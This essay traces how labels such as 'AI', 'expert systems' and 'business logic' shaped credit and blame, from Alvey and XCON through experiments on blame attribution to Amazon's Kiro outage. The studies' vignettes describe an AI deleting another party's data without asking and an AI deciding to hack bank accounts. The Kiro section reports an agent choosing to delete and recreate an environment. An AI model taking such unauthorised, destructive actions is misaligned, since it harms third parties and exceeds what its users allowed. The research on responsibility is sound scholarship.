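An official evaluation of Alvey's IKBS work judged it a big success in reviving the fortunes of "Artificial Intelligence" in Britain, according to a summary in *Contemporary Cybernetics*. AI, the older name, thus received the credit for work the government had funded as IKBS. One would expect this given the incentives, although the evaluator may simply have used the term that readers knew.

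Critics of Alvey blamed companies and ministers rather than AI. Georghiou's team found that the programme had largely met its technical objectives but that few British firms could or would exploit the results. Academics criticised their industrial partners, and a contract delayed one project by requiring British hardware that someone compared to a Trabant beside a Ferrari. A 1991 newspaper editorial drew a lesson about the limits of industrial policy. The absence of "AI" from the programme's title may have helped to direct criticism towards companies and ministers, but they may simply have deserved it. The evaluation does not distinguish between these explanations.

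### How an expert system works

Two if-then rules are enough to show how an expert system reasons. Suppose a computer manufacturer uses them to check its orders:

1. If an order includes a disk drive but no disk controller, add a controller.
2. If an order includes more circuit boards than its cabinet has slots, add a second cabinet.

A customer orders a disk drive, six circuit boards and a cabinet with six slots, but forgets the controller. The inference engine, the part of the program that applies the rules, compares each rule with the order. Only the first rule applies, so the program adds a controller. The controller is also a circuit board, so the order now has seven boards for six slots. The second rule now applies, and the program adds another cabinet. Neither rule mentions both disk drives and cabinets, but by applying them in turn the program infers that this drive requires a second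 cabinet, and it can print the two rules to explain why.

Knowledge engineers wrote the rules. Haigh describes how they interviewed specialists, drafted rules, ran the program on test cases, and traced each mistake back through the chain of rules that produced it. The text of the Computer History Museum's 1985–86 exhibit *Expert Systems Wall* describes the rules as very explicit statements of how human experts reason. It reports that industry was using several hundred such systems for tasks ranging from canning soup to planning space missions.

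These programs typically fail when their rules go out of date. If the manufacturer introduces a cabinet with eight slots and nobody updates the figure in the program, it will sell customers second cabinets they don't need. The inference engine still works as before, and anyone who reads the rules can find the mistake, but the manufacturer has nobody whose job is to keep the rules up to date.

### The boom and its brand

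John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed XCON, the best-known expert system, for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which sold computers in many combinations of parts. XCON turned a customer's requirements into a complete configuration, and its first release used 480 rules. Haigh recounts that textbooks and magazines routinely credited it with cutting months from delivery times. DEC estimated that XCON and a companion program saved the company over $40 million a year.

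By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its internal expert systems, and in 1990 Lam put XCON and a companion program at something approaching 20,000 to 30,000 rules. Even at $100,000 each, those staff would have cost about $6 million a year, far less than DEC was saving if its own estimate was right. Few companies were as large. At that rate, a firm that hoped to save $1 million a year would have spent all of it on ten maintenance staff. Haigh says that most companies struggled to build the skills they needed, and that firms which bought software to automate expertise ended up hiring new experts to maintain it.

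Promoters often presented "expert systems" as a less controversial alternative to "artificial intelligence". A later study of British firms, *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, called them "the more acceptable face" of 1980s AI. The new name was more accurate in that it described a particular kind of program with a narrow job, whereas "AI" could mean almost anything. But calling a program an expert was also an ambitious claim. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor most closely associated with the approach, maintained that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match the decisions of a high-functioning professional.

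The new name didn't protect expert systems from AI's reputation for long. Teschler, in *Trends in the marketing of expert system technology*, recalled that many otherwise sophisticated technologists had put them in the same category as orbiting missile defences and thinking machines. According to Haigh's chart of word frequencies, "expert systems" appeared in print about as often as "artificial intelligence" in the late 1980s. Use of both terms declined steeply in the 1990s, with "expert systems" falling faster.

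Expert systems were already difficult to count. A trade newsletter's review of the 1989 market, Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?*, relied on vendors' reports of their sales and of how they believed customers were using the products. Its editor admitted that the method was "less than scientific" and that confusion over how to classify applications made the counts approximate. Without agreement on which programs were expert systems while the industry was doing well, nobody could measure very well how many failed in the downturn.

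### McDermott's warning and "business logic"

In 1984, while AI was still attracting plenty of money, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel on "The Dark Ages of AI". Drew McDermott of Yale (not the McDermott who designed XCON) introduced it by describing a worst case in which the US military's programme collapsed, Japan gave up, every startup failed, and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He ended the scenario with "Everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else."

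McDermott expected people to rename their work because they needed funds, not because anyone had accused them of causing harm. Renaming a project to keep a laboratory open may harm nobody else, though it may mislead whoever awards the next grant.

He called the scenario unlikely, but much of it happened. At the end of 1987 DARPA, the US military's research agency, abandoned its flagship plan for a self-driving land vehicle, and it later moved its computing effort towards high-speed numerical work. In a second *Communications of the ACM* column, *Between the Booms*, Haigh writes that software groups inside companies could no longer expect the word "AI" to win resources or respect, and that some continued under other names. During the 1980s people had used the term "expert system" for almost any program that automated a complex process with encoded rules. In the 1990s the industry rebranded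 the same basic idea as "business logic", as part of a move to systems that spread work across several computers.

"Everybody" was an exaggeration. Haigh has seen no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that established AI professors left for other areas in large numbers. Professors with permanent posts could keep calling their work AI more easily than startups with products to sell.

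IntelliCorp sold software for building expert systems, then switched to object-oriented programming, a way of organising software around types of things and their properties. In Software Memories' *AI memories*, a former financial analyst considers object-oriented programming a better fit for how the product worked, and recalls that the standard demonstration was what people would now call a simple dashboard. AI researchers had developed a very similar way of organising knowledge in the 1970s. The case is hard to classify because IntelliCorp had an obvious commercial reason to leave a shrinking market, but its new label may also have described its software more accurately.

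### Why early expert systems fell out of use

In *Early Expert-Systems*, Grandon Gill (1995) investigated what became of the first commercial expert systems. Gill started from a 1987 catalogue of applications, located an important subset through a telephone survey, and gathered detailed information on each one. By 1992 about a third were still thriving. Companies had abandoned most of the others or let them fall into disuse.

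Gill found that many expert systems were short-lived mainly because users did not accept them, their developers left, nobody managed the change from building them to maintaining them, or the organisation's priorities shifted. Failure to meet technical or economic goals did not explain their short lives. In a survey of British business prepared under the Alvey programme, d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins similarly found that weak commitment from managers, secrecy and poor organisation held expert systems back.

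Both findings need some caution. A developer who answers a telephone call about an abandoned project may prefer to blame the managers. "Managerial" is also a choice of description, like "user error" in the benefits office. Losing a developer ends only those programs that can't run for long without one, and that dependence can be described as a technical weakness. In the eight-slot cabinet example, one investigator could record that managers failed to assign anyone to maintenance, while another could record a technical weakness because the program couldn't detect that its rules were out of date.

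Michie gave a more technical explanation. He argued that knowledge engineers had relied too heavily on interviews, because skilled people often can't say how they do what they do. A trained typist can type the alphabet in a few seconds, but takes several minutes to write the letters in their places on a blank keyboard diagram. By Michie's account, the companies that were making money used programs to work out rules from experts' recorded decisions. One system built this way, for Siemens, had more than 30,000 rules.

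Michie's explanation doesn't necessarily contradict Gill's. A catalogue of applications lists systems that were built, so it will miss most of the projects that failed because no one could extract the rules. Management may have ended most of the systems that worked, while the interview method may have kept many others from ever working.

"AI failed" is a poor summary of this period because some expert systems stayed in use. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 in use, some of which had cut tasks from days to minutes or seconds. People rarely publish articles about systems they have abandoned, so the failure rate can't be inferred from this figure, but it does show that expert systems could do useful work in many kinds of business. Gill reports that over much the same period the commercial market reached about a tenth of a predicted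 $4 billion. An investor who lost money in that market and a factory manager whose system still ran every day could reasonably disagree about whether expert systems had failed.

Suppose a company in 1992 abandons a system for approving customer credit because the two people who understood its rules have left. If the directors conclude that "AI failed", they will probably avoid anything called AI. Five years later they buy a business-logic package with several hundred credit rules, again without deciding who will maintain them. If they had concluded that "we lost the people who understood the rules", the lesson would have applied to the second purchase.

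Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases. Both began as bold, disputed ideas, produced impressive prototypes, and reached the market through startups with close links to universities. Companies such as Oracle made databases standard business equipment, but expert systems required skills that most customers failed to build. A company that understood this would have asked about training and maintenance before buying any complicated software, whatever it was called.

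It is unclear how often the lesson was lost. Some software groups kept working on the same kind of program under a new name, so their members may have remembered what had gone wrong. Investors and senior managers, who knew the technology mainly by its label, were more likely to forget. Researchers could test this by tracing business-logic projects of the 1990s, as Gill traced expert systems, and comparing companies that kept their old teams with those that started again.

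### Who would pay for bad advice

By 1990 people had also begun to ask who would be legally liable if an expert system gave harmful advice. *Expert Systems: A Question of Liability?* (1990), an article by Kathleen Mykytyn, Peter Mykytyn and Craig Slinkman for managers and developers of information systems, drew attention to the legal risks to people who build expert systems, including the specialists who supply the knowledge.

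American courts generally apply strict liability to defective products that injure people, but they judge professional advice under negligence, based on whether the adviser took reasonable care. It was therefore especially important whether an expert system was classified as a product or as advice. It resembles both, because a company can sell it in a box like a product, but it gives advice like a consultant.

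A program that recommends drug doses might omit a warning about kidney disease, and a patient with the disease might then be injured. If a court treats the program as a product, the patient has to show that it was defective and that the defect caused the injury. If the court treats it as a service, the patient has to show that someone was careless, perhaps the specialist who forgot the warning, the knowledge engineer who tested too few cases, or the doctor who followed the recommendation without checking it.

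Either "AI" or "software" might be a product or a service, so changing the label would not decide this case. Other labels could matter more, because a seller that calls its program an "expert" encourages doctors to rely on it, while "decision aid" suggests that the doctor still decides. American regulators faced related questions about medical software in the same decade.

Articles like this one analyse what courts might do. They don't show that any developer escaped a claim by renaming its product. To establish that, a historian would need evidence that someone was harmed, that responsibility was disputed, and that a different name would have changed the result. The histories of Alvey and "business logic" contain no such case. They show that researchers and companies chose names to protect their funds and reputations, but not whether anyone else was blamed in their place.

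### Successes outside the label

The definition of AI also excluded methods that later became central to the field. The topics in the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop included "neuron nets", early neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strength of many simple connections. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network with one layer of adjustable connections could recognise only a limited range of patterns. Meanwhile Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had successfully promoted the view that brains and computers are both machines for processing symbols.

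By the 1980s neural networks had nearly vanished from the main AI textbooks. Patrick Winston's did not mention them, according to Haigh, even though Winston specialised in machine learning and computer vision. Elaine Rich, whose definition of AI refers to what people do better "at the moment", gave them two sentences in 1983. She wrote that "none of them have met with any degree of success", referring to programs that start from a random network, and declined to discuss them further. This resembles the expulsion that Gieryn described, but Rich's reason was also an ordinary scientific one, since the method had produced little and a textbook has limited space.

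Research continued in psychology and engineering departments, often under the names "pattern recognition" and "machine learning". In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams demonstrated a way to train networks with several layers. Bell Labs applied neural networks to handwritten digits, and by 1996 commercial cheque-reading machines used its technology. If one of those machines had misread a cheque, the bank's customer would probably have heard about a scanning error. Today a journalist could call the same mistake an AI error, because "AI" now refers mainly to systems that use neural networks.

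Not all of these researchers had changed their label. Haigh cites the historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek, who argues that many people in pattern recognition had never thought of themselves as part of AI. If so, they were not hiding a link to AI by calling their work "machine learning." Others revived an approach that AI researchers had rejected, so they had little reason to call it AI, particularly once the name had lost its appeal.

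Speech recognition at IBM is a clearer case of a success that was never labelled AI. Lighthill had written in 1972 that large expenditure on machine recognition of ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted". Many AI researchers believed that a program would need extensive knowledge of the world to work out what a speaker meant. During the 1970s Fred Jelinek's group at IBM instead used large amounts of text to estimate how likely one word is to follow another. For example, the same sounds could be either "strong tea" or "strong tee". If the first phrase appears 200 times in the text and the second only twice, the program will favour "tea" without using any facts about drinks or golf.

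By 1984 IBM's system could reliably transcribe words from a vocabulary of 5,000, although a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. The US military's research agency had classified the same task as AI in its own speech programme of the 1970s, but IBM did not think of Jelinek's work that way. Decades later IBM called Watson AI, though it answered quiz questions by finding statistically similar phrases in a large collection of documents. By the time Watson beat human champions on television in 2011, the company evidently saw an advantage in the label.

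### New names for new methods

Some name changes followed real changes in how programs worked. Expert systems got their rules from people, whereas Jelinek's speech recogniser got its probabilities from text. Haigh recounts that by about 1992 statistical methods had displaced handwritten rules in mainstream language research. Within AI, Judea Pearl had developed networks that connect beliefs to evidence and revise their probabilities as new data arrive. A leading 1995 textbook called its approach "modern". A researcher who moved from writing grammar rules to estimating probabilities had a good reason to describe the work differently, even if the new description also attracted money.

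Sometimes the meaning of "AI" changed while the method stayed the same. DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of chemical compounds, depended on detailed knowledge from human chemists. Lighthill praised it in 1972, but he regarded its need for so much human knowledge as a serious setback to the more extreme claims for AI. In 1990 Lam called it "a jewel in the AI crown", because people had come to count knowledge-based programs as an important part of AI through what he called a "gradual process of redefinition". Lighthill had discussed DENDRAL and given much of the credit to human knowledge, but someone reading only Lam's account would think he had overlooked one of AI's successes.

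An investigator could therefore learn different things from the names "business logic" and "machine learning", although both became popular while AI was out of favour. "Business logic" usually referred to a written rule, like those in the benefits office's calculator. After a "machine learning" system failed, the investigator would have to ask who chose the examples and who decided that the results were good enough to use.

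## Experiments on labels, blame and fault

Experiments can show how people react to a name. Letters, memoirs and evaluations seldom record this, though they can show why someone chose the name. A researcher writes two versions of a story, gives each participant one at random, and compares the answers. If the groups are large enough and the versions differ by only one word, that word is the likely cause of any difference in the answers.

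These studies sacrifice realism, since most participants were online volunteers who earned a small fee for reading a few paragraphs about strangers and giving ratings. Their answers are better evidence of first reactions than of what a jury would conclude after weeks of argument.

### Does the word alone change judgement?

In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) tested ten terms that researchers use for software that makes decisions or helps people make them. In their first experiment, 397 participants, mostly from the United Kingdom, each saw one term, such as "computer", "algorithm", "robot", "artificial intelligence" or "sophisticated statistical model", with no description of a particular system. They rated how tangible, complex, controllable, familiar, humanlike and capable they considered what the term referred to.

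The term affected all six ratings. It accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in familiarity and 36 per cent in tangibility, but these two figures are weak evidence about labels, because "computer" and "artificial intelligence" have different meanings and a computer is easier to picture. The term accounted for 18 per cent of the variation in capability, 14 per cent each in controllability and human-likeness, and 11 per cent in complexity.

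Controllability matters most for blame. Participants thought people have more control over a "computer program" than over "artificial intelligence", which they also saw as more humanlike than most of the other terms. This fits the idea that plainer words such as "program" or "tool" imply that somebody was in charge.

The same participants then compared the system their term described with a human at 13 tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. The term made no significant difference to these comparisons. Langer and colleagues suspect that comparing the system with a human led participants to read every term as "not a human".

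Their second experiment is a better test of labels because it put different words into the same story. The 622 participants read about a worker. In one story a system assigns him to check a machine part in a factory, and in the other it rates his performance from recordings of his calls with customers. The system had one of six names, or "a manager" made the decision instead. Participants thought the decision fairer when it came from "an algorithm" or "a sophisticated statistical model" than from "artificial intelligence". They also trusted those two, and "a robot", more than "artificial intelligence". Langer and colleagues describe these differences as overall ones, but their regression uses the customer-call story as its baseline, so strictly the differences apply to that story. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings of any system for judging calls but the worst in the factory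 story. The term made no difference on a longer scale, which had seven questions about whether the procedure was just.

The choice of word can also change what a researcher concludes. Lee had found that people trusted an algorithm about as much as a manager to assign work. Langer and colleagues got the same result when they called the system a "computer program" or a "robot". When they called it "artificial intelligence", an "algorithm" or either of two other terms, participants trusted it significantly less than the manager. Only about 44 people read each version of the story, so chance may explain some of these differences. Still, a finding about "AI" may not hold for "algorithm", and the experiments on failure don't all use the same word.

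In a later Chilean study, *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026) measured both preferences and behaviour. They first asked 115 people whose advice they would prefer when predicting stock prices or measuring romantic attraction. They then gave 568 people advice from a system under one of several names and measured how far each person moved from a first estimate towards the advice, as a proportion of the gap between the two. Someone who guesses 100, is advised 120 and settles on 115 has given the advice a weight of 0.75. In both tasks, participants preferred an "algorithm" to a "chatbot" and gave more weight to advice from a system called an "algorithm". This may be partly a sensible response to the names' meanings, since "chatbot" describes a program that converses and "algorithm" doesn't.

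Nothing goes wrong for Chris, and neither study measured blame. Both show that a word can change how much people trust a system before it fails. This could affect blame indirectly, since a user who follows bad advice because of its label could be blamed for acting on it.

### Does one failure taint others?

In 2016 the state of Arkansas recalculated the home care allowance of Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, and cut it from 56 hours a week to 32. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, gave 205 people a news article about her case. Half read that an algorithm had done the recalculation, as it had in reality, and half read that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to get such calculations wrong in Kentucky.

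The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. Longoni and colleagues found similar gaps with other cases, in a nationally representative sample of 300 Americans (4.81 against 4.30) and among 202 people with a background in computing or high technology (5.30 against 4.78). They use the term "algorithmic transference" for people's tendency to generalise one algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than they generalise one person's failure to other people. The article reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants, meaning that the researchers recorded their plans for each study before collecting the data.

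The effect is modest. In these three studies the gap was about 0.35 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the answers spread). If one reader were picked at random from each group, the reader who had read about an algorithm would give the higher rating about 60 per cent of the time.

Longoni and colleagues attribute the effect to people seeing algorithms as more alike than humans. In a study, they told all 502 participants that 35 to 40 per cent of unemployment benefit calculations are inaccurate, so that both groups started from the same error rate. Participants again generalised more from the algorithm than from the person. They also rated algorithms that do this work as more alike than people who do it (5.60 against 4.46), and this difference could account statistically for about 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in generalisation. Scores on a 16-question test about AI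 and algorithms made no difference.

A further study with 403 people changed the belief itself by having some participants read that states use different contractors and that their algorithms have very little in common. The expected failure of the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, no longer significantly different from the 4.45 for a second person. This is stronger evidence than the statistical analysis, though the passage came close to telling participants what to answer.

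Human oversight also seemed to remove the effect. After reading about a failed algorithm in Michigan, participants gave an algorithm in Ohio an average rating of 5.39 if it would make the final decision and 4.30 if it would only assist a person who did. But the passage also called the first arrangement "artificial intelligence" and the second "augmented intelligence", so the person, the name or both may have reassured participants. Separating the two would require a group that read the name "augmented intelligence" for an algorithm that made the final decision itself. The distinction matters in practice because a company can quickly adopt the phrase and keep using it even when the person making the decision is a caseworker with only ninety seconds per claim.

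Transference might lead some people to go without money they are entitled to because a different agency's software failed. In three more studies, participants who read about an algorithm's mistakes were less willing to apply for benefits, or to submit a complaint to get help, at another agency that also used an algorithm. The gap was largest, at about half a standard deviation, among parents and expectant parents considering family assistance.

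These experiments compare algorithms with people, so they can't show that dropping the word "AI" would stop readers from generalising from one failure. If anything, they suggest that saying "algorithm" instead would not help, since most participants read that word and generalised anyway. The comparison is also a little uneven, because one algorithm can process a whole state's claims, but a single clerk who miscalculates everyone's benefits is hard to imagine. Participants may have treated that clerk as a freak case.

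Generalising from one system's failure to others is sometimes reasonable, because offices that share a supplier may also share its faults. Longoni and colleagues think it is often a mistake, because agencies build their systems separately or buy them from different contractors. A claimant can't tell from a word like "AI" or "software" whether offices share a supplier or its faults.

Companies may have conflicting interests in how a failure is described. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, cited by Longoni and colleagues, found that people judge a brand less harshly when an algorithm caused the harm than when a person did. A firm that blames its algorithm might therefore protect its own name while making people more suspicious of other firms' algorithms. Those firms would then have a reason to reply that the product was never real AI, which is the kind of expulsion Gieryn described. In a side study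 by Longoni and colleagues, when participants read that a brand had made the errors, they generalised to another brand no more than people did from one person to another. Naming the organisation that failed, instead of its technology, may limit the damage to others and is usually more informative.

### Where fault goes when the AI cannot bear it

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) directly measured judgements of who was at fault in a past failure, rather than ratings of how likely the next system is to fail. Its 199 American participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, acted as jurors. They first had to pass a short course on legal fault. They could assign fault only for a careless act that helped to cause the harm and made such harm foreseeable.

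Each participant judged two of four stories, giving 398 records. In one story, a restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix his slow website, which runs on a server he shares with a neighbour who sells electronics. The AI finds the server full and deletes old data without asking. Most of the data belongs to the neighbour, who had ignored two emails recommending backups and loses $100,000. Fault could lie with the neighbour (the victim), the restaurant owner (the user), the company that developed and deployed the AI, or the AI itself.

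The experiment had three phases. Participants first divided 100 points of fault among all four candidates. Then they learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and they divided the points again among the remaining three. Finally, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and they divided the points a third time while an on-screen calculator showed what each party would owe or receive.

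In the first phase, 36 per cent of participants who passed the attention checks gave the AI some fault in at least one story. The AI got some fault in 37 to 40 per cent of records for the two stories in which its company had contributed to the harm, but in only 10 to 16 per cent for the two in which the company had not, so these participants did not seem to blame the AI by reflex. One participant gave the AI 65 points for deleting the data "without checking with anyone first" and saw no reason to blame the company separately.

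Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for cases where jurors first assign fault to the AI, then shift it to the user or the victim instead of the deployer. Whether a juror's second answer counts as leakage depends on the baseline, such as a first answer that gives 50 points to the deployer, 20 to the user, 20 to the AI and 10 to the victim.

Under one baseline, the deployer is responsible for everything its system does, much as an employer is responsible for what an employee does. All 20 of the AI's points go to the deployer, so the deployer has 70 points, the user 20 and the victim 10. Any fault that shifts to the user or victim above these amounts is absolute leakage.

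The other baseline keeps the three remaining parties' shares in their original proportions. Those shares total 80 points, so each is divided by 0.8, which gives 62.5 for the deployer, 25 for the user and 12.5 for the victim. In general, if the AI had *a* points, a party with *s* points has a baseline of 100*s*/(100 − *a*). Only fault beyond these figures is proportional leakage. Nguyen and colleagues chose this method because American law more often divides an absent or bankrupt party's portion in proportion to fault than equally. They also ignore changes of up to one point or a tenth of the AI's original share, whichever is larger, which here is two points.

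Three possible second answers show the difference. Each is paired with the amount the victim could recover on a $100,000 loss. Under comparative negligence, a court deducts the victim's share of fault from the award. Under contributory negligence, a victim with any fault gets nothing.

| What the juror does with the AI's 20 points | Deployer / user / victim | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage | Comparative negligence | Contributory negligence |
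|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives them all to the deployer | 70 / 20 / 10 | None | None | $90,000 | $0 |
| Keeps the old proportions | 62.5 / 25 / 12.5 | 7.5 points | None | $87,500 | $0 |
| Splits them between user and victim | 50 / 30 / 20 | 20 points | 12.5 points | $80,000 | $0 |

The victim can also lose money when fault shifts to the user. If each defendant owes only its own share and the user can't pay, the victim collects only $70,000, $62,500 or $50,000 from the deployer. Nguyen and colleagues propose letting victims collect the whole award from any careless deployer or user. This would help when fault shifts to a user who can't pay, but not when it shifts to the victim.

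The last column is all zeros because this victim was partly at fault from the start. Contributory negligence is most dangerous for a victim who was initially assigned no fault. If a juror first gives 60 points to the deployer, 20 to the user and 20 to the AI, then moves one point to the victim in the second round, a $100,000 award falls to zero. That shift would not count as leakage because it is within the study's tolerance.

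Fault leaked in 71 of the 97 records that had blamed the AI (73 per cent) when measured against the first baseline. It went to the user alone in 31 records, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. Against the proportional baseline, it leaked in 26 of 95 records (27 per cent). This count excludes two participants who had given the AI all the fault, which left no proportions to preserve. The higher figure is right for someone who believes that a deployer should answer fully for its AI. The lower figure is safer evidence of how people think, because the 73 per cent includes participants who only scaled up their earlier answers.

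Both percentages leave out the majority who never blamed the AI. Leakage occurred in about 7 to 18 per cent of all the records that passed the checks. No group divided the fault a second time without learning about the AI's legal status, so some of the changes may be ordinary second thoughts. Since one company both developed and deployed the AI in every story, the experiment can't show how people would divide fault between a vendor and its customer.

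Leakage overlaps with Elish's moral crumple zone when people assign fault to the user, but her concept concerns operators, and a victim may never have used the system.

In the third phase, some participants learned a rule with a cut-off, such as contributory negligence, and others learned only rules without one. Few changed their findings enough to cross a cut-off. This happened in 10 of 258 records in the first group and 3 of 131 in the second. But a pooled analysis found a small shift of about four percentage points in the victim's favour.

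Very few participants crossed a threshold, and none of them mentioned the money when explaining their answers. One raised the deployer's fault from 10 to exactly 51, the level at which the company could have to pay the whole award, by assuming that the company had assured the user his data would be safe. The story included no such assurance. Another cut the victim's fault from 50 to 49, just enough to save the claim, and repeated the old reasons almost word for word. If ordinary people with nothing at stake can do this, a company's factual-sounding reason for adopting a new description is weak evidence of its actual motive.

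### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Two other sets of experiments from 2026 appear to contradict each other. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* that people hold a human more responsible for a mistake when the human's teammate is an AI, but *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* reports that people judge an AI more harshly than its user.

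Nyilasy and colleagues ran four studies with 1,801 participants, none of them preregistered. In the first, 302 people imagined processing bank loans with either an AI system or a colleague. In the scenario, an internal audit found the team responsible for discriminatory lending but did not establish which member had caused it. Participants divided 100 points of responsibility between themselves and their teammate, taking 48 when the teammate was an AI and 41 when it was a colleague. In the later studies the gap was 9 to 14 points, and it appeared whether participants judged themselves or somebody else, and whether the harm was serious or only a filing error.

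In the other set, a user asks an AI to make money and the AI decides to hack bank accounts. Fifty participants rated the AI's and the user's blame on separate scales from 0 to 100, and gave the AI 78 and the user 45.

Part of the conflict is only apparent, because the studies make different comparisons. The bank-hacking study compares an AI with a human in the same story. Nyilasy and colleagues compare a human who has an AI teammate with a human who has a human one. Both results can hold at once, and they did in the first loan study. Participants took more responsibility when working with an AI than with a human colleague, but they still assigned 52 points to the AI and 48 to themselves.

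The stories also differ in what the reader knows. Readers of the hacking story know that the AI chose the crime and that the user asked for something harmless. When the researchers changed the story so that the user ordered the hacking, the result reversed, with 87 for the user and 47 for the AI. In the loan stories, participants don't know who made the mistake, so they have to rely on general ideas about who is in charge.

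The response format also matters. On separate scales, participants can blame two parties heavily, and the 78 and 45 in the hacking study add up to 123. A slider between the human and the AI leaves out the bank and the vendor, so any responsibility participants don't give to the AI goes to the human. The slider therefore can't distinguish extra blame for an employee from extra blame for the employer. Suppose someone gives the bank 60 points of responsibility and each of two human colleagues 20. The slider shows only the colleagues, so it will be at 50. If an AI replaces one colleague and the same person gives the bank 68, the human 20 and the AI 12, the human's share of the total stays the same and only the bank's rises. But the slider moves to 62.5, close to the 64 to 66 points that observers actually gave the human.

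Both sets of researchers point to autonomy, meaning how freely each party seemed to choose. Participants in the loan studies rated the human as more autonomous than the AI, and this difference could statistically account for 5.3 points of a 12.2-point gap. But they rated autonomy after dividing the responsibility, so some may have been justifying their earlier answer. In the hacking story, participants blamed the AI more when it chose its own method, but no more when it also chose its own goal. In a version with the roles swapped, an AI asked for money and a human decided to hack the banks. Participants gave the human a blame rating of about 94, compared with 74 for an AI that had made the same choice. People can evidently blame an AI more than an innocent user and still hold a human to a higher standard.

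In one experiment in *How do people react to AI failure?* (Jones-Jang and Park, 2023), 541 American adults read about a patient who died after brain surgery or a plaintiff who lost a lawsuit, with either humans or AI robots as the surgeon or jury. They rated the AI's decision as less fair than the humans' (2.28 against 2.72 out of 5). Two opposing reactions contributed to this rating. People expect machines to perform consistently and judge them severely when they don't, but they also think machines have less control over the outcome, which makes them more lenient. This helps to explain why results vary so much from one story to the next, since a story that brings out one belief more than the other could shift the result in either direction.

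This suggests that a vendor could influence blame without using the word "AI". Advertisements that promise consistent accuracy should make people harsher when the product fails. An apology that stresses how little the software decides should make them more lenient towards the software and perhaps harsher towards the user. There is little evidence, however, that a label shifts blame by making a machine seem human. Nguyen and colleagues found that participants who attributed more of a mind to the AI systems they use every day were hardly more likely to assign fault to the AI in the stories, and perceptions of mind didn't explain the results of Nyilasy and colleagues either.

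### The missing comparison

None of these studies describes the same real failure as AI to some people and as not AI to others, and then measures the blame for everyone involved. The closest is a version of the hacking story that splits the AI into a language model that plans the theft and a separate tool that carries it out. The events are otherwise the same, yet the user's blame fell from 50 to 28. Participants rated the tool about as much a cause of the theft as the other group rated the undivided AI. A more detailed description of a machine may therefore draw attention away from the person using it. But the researchers recruited the two groups separately, and one group rated three parties instead of two, so the description may not have caused the whole drop.

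A proper test would need a system for which "an AI system" and "a computer program" are both defensible labels, such as a rule-based program like the benefits office's calculator. Otherwise one group would read something false, and the experiment would measure the effect of misinformation. All the participants would read the same account of a real error, covering what the program did, who wrote its rules, who approved them and who could have overruled it. Only the label would vary, perhaps with "the system" as a third option. The experiment would have to exclude people from the place where the error happened, as Longoni and colleagues did, because they might recognise the case.

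Participants should then rate every party, including the vendor, the managers and the claimant, on a separate scale and also divide 100 points among them. The separate ratings would show whether a label changes the total amount of blame, and the division would show whether it moves blame between parties. The study would need to be fairly large. Nyilasy and colleagues calculated that detecting an effect of 0.35 standard deviations takes about 130 people per group. Swapping one name for another probably has a smaller effect than swapping a machine for a person, and detecting an effect of 0.2 would take almost 400 people per group, or about 1,200 for three names.

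If people blamed managers less and the program more when it was called an "AI system", that would support Nissenbaum's account of the computer as scapegoat. If calling it a "computer program" led them to put more blame on the caseworker who had failed to overrule it, that would support Elish's account. The label might also make no difference once people knew who had written and approved the rules. In that case, the best protection against a misleading label would be to publish those people's names with the first account of the failure.

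## Company accounts of failures involving AI tools

A company explaining its own failure has far more at stake than a volunteer in an experiment, because customers may leave and the tool that failed may be one the company sells. Its public statements are good evidence of how and when it described the failure, but not of why it chose that description. Outsiders can seldom check whether the description is true without the system's logs, which record what it did. Reporters can supply some of the missing information, but they often depend on anonymous employees who have opinions of their own.

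### Amazon's Cost Explorer disruption

In mid-December 2025, customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, lost the use of Cost Explorer in part of mainland China. The service shows customers what they are spending. The interruption became public two months later, when the Financial Times article *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026) reported that it had lasted 13 hours and followed changes by Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. Kiro is an agent, meaning it can carry out a series of steps itself instead of only suggesting them. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had allowed Kiro to make the changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

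Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It had already told the newspaper that it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved", as quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

Some of Amazon's corrections were fair. The disruption was limited to one service in one of 39 AWS regions and did not affect computing, storage or databases, so a headline about a bot that "took down" AWS wrongly suggests that much of the internet failed too. Amazon says no customer asked about the disruption. It also rejected as "entirely false" the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, which leaves open whether an AI tool was involved.

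Both sides had reasons to favour their own version. Amazon sells agents like Kiro, as GeekWire points out, so it had a reason to play down the tool's part in the outages. Rosner-Uddin reports that the outages had led some employees to doubt the company's push to roll out AI coding assistants. An employee who wants a slower rollout has a reason to emphasise the tool's part.

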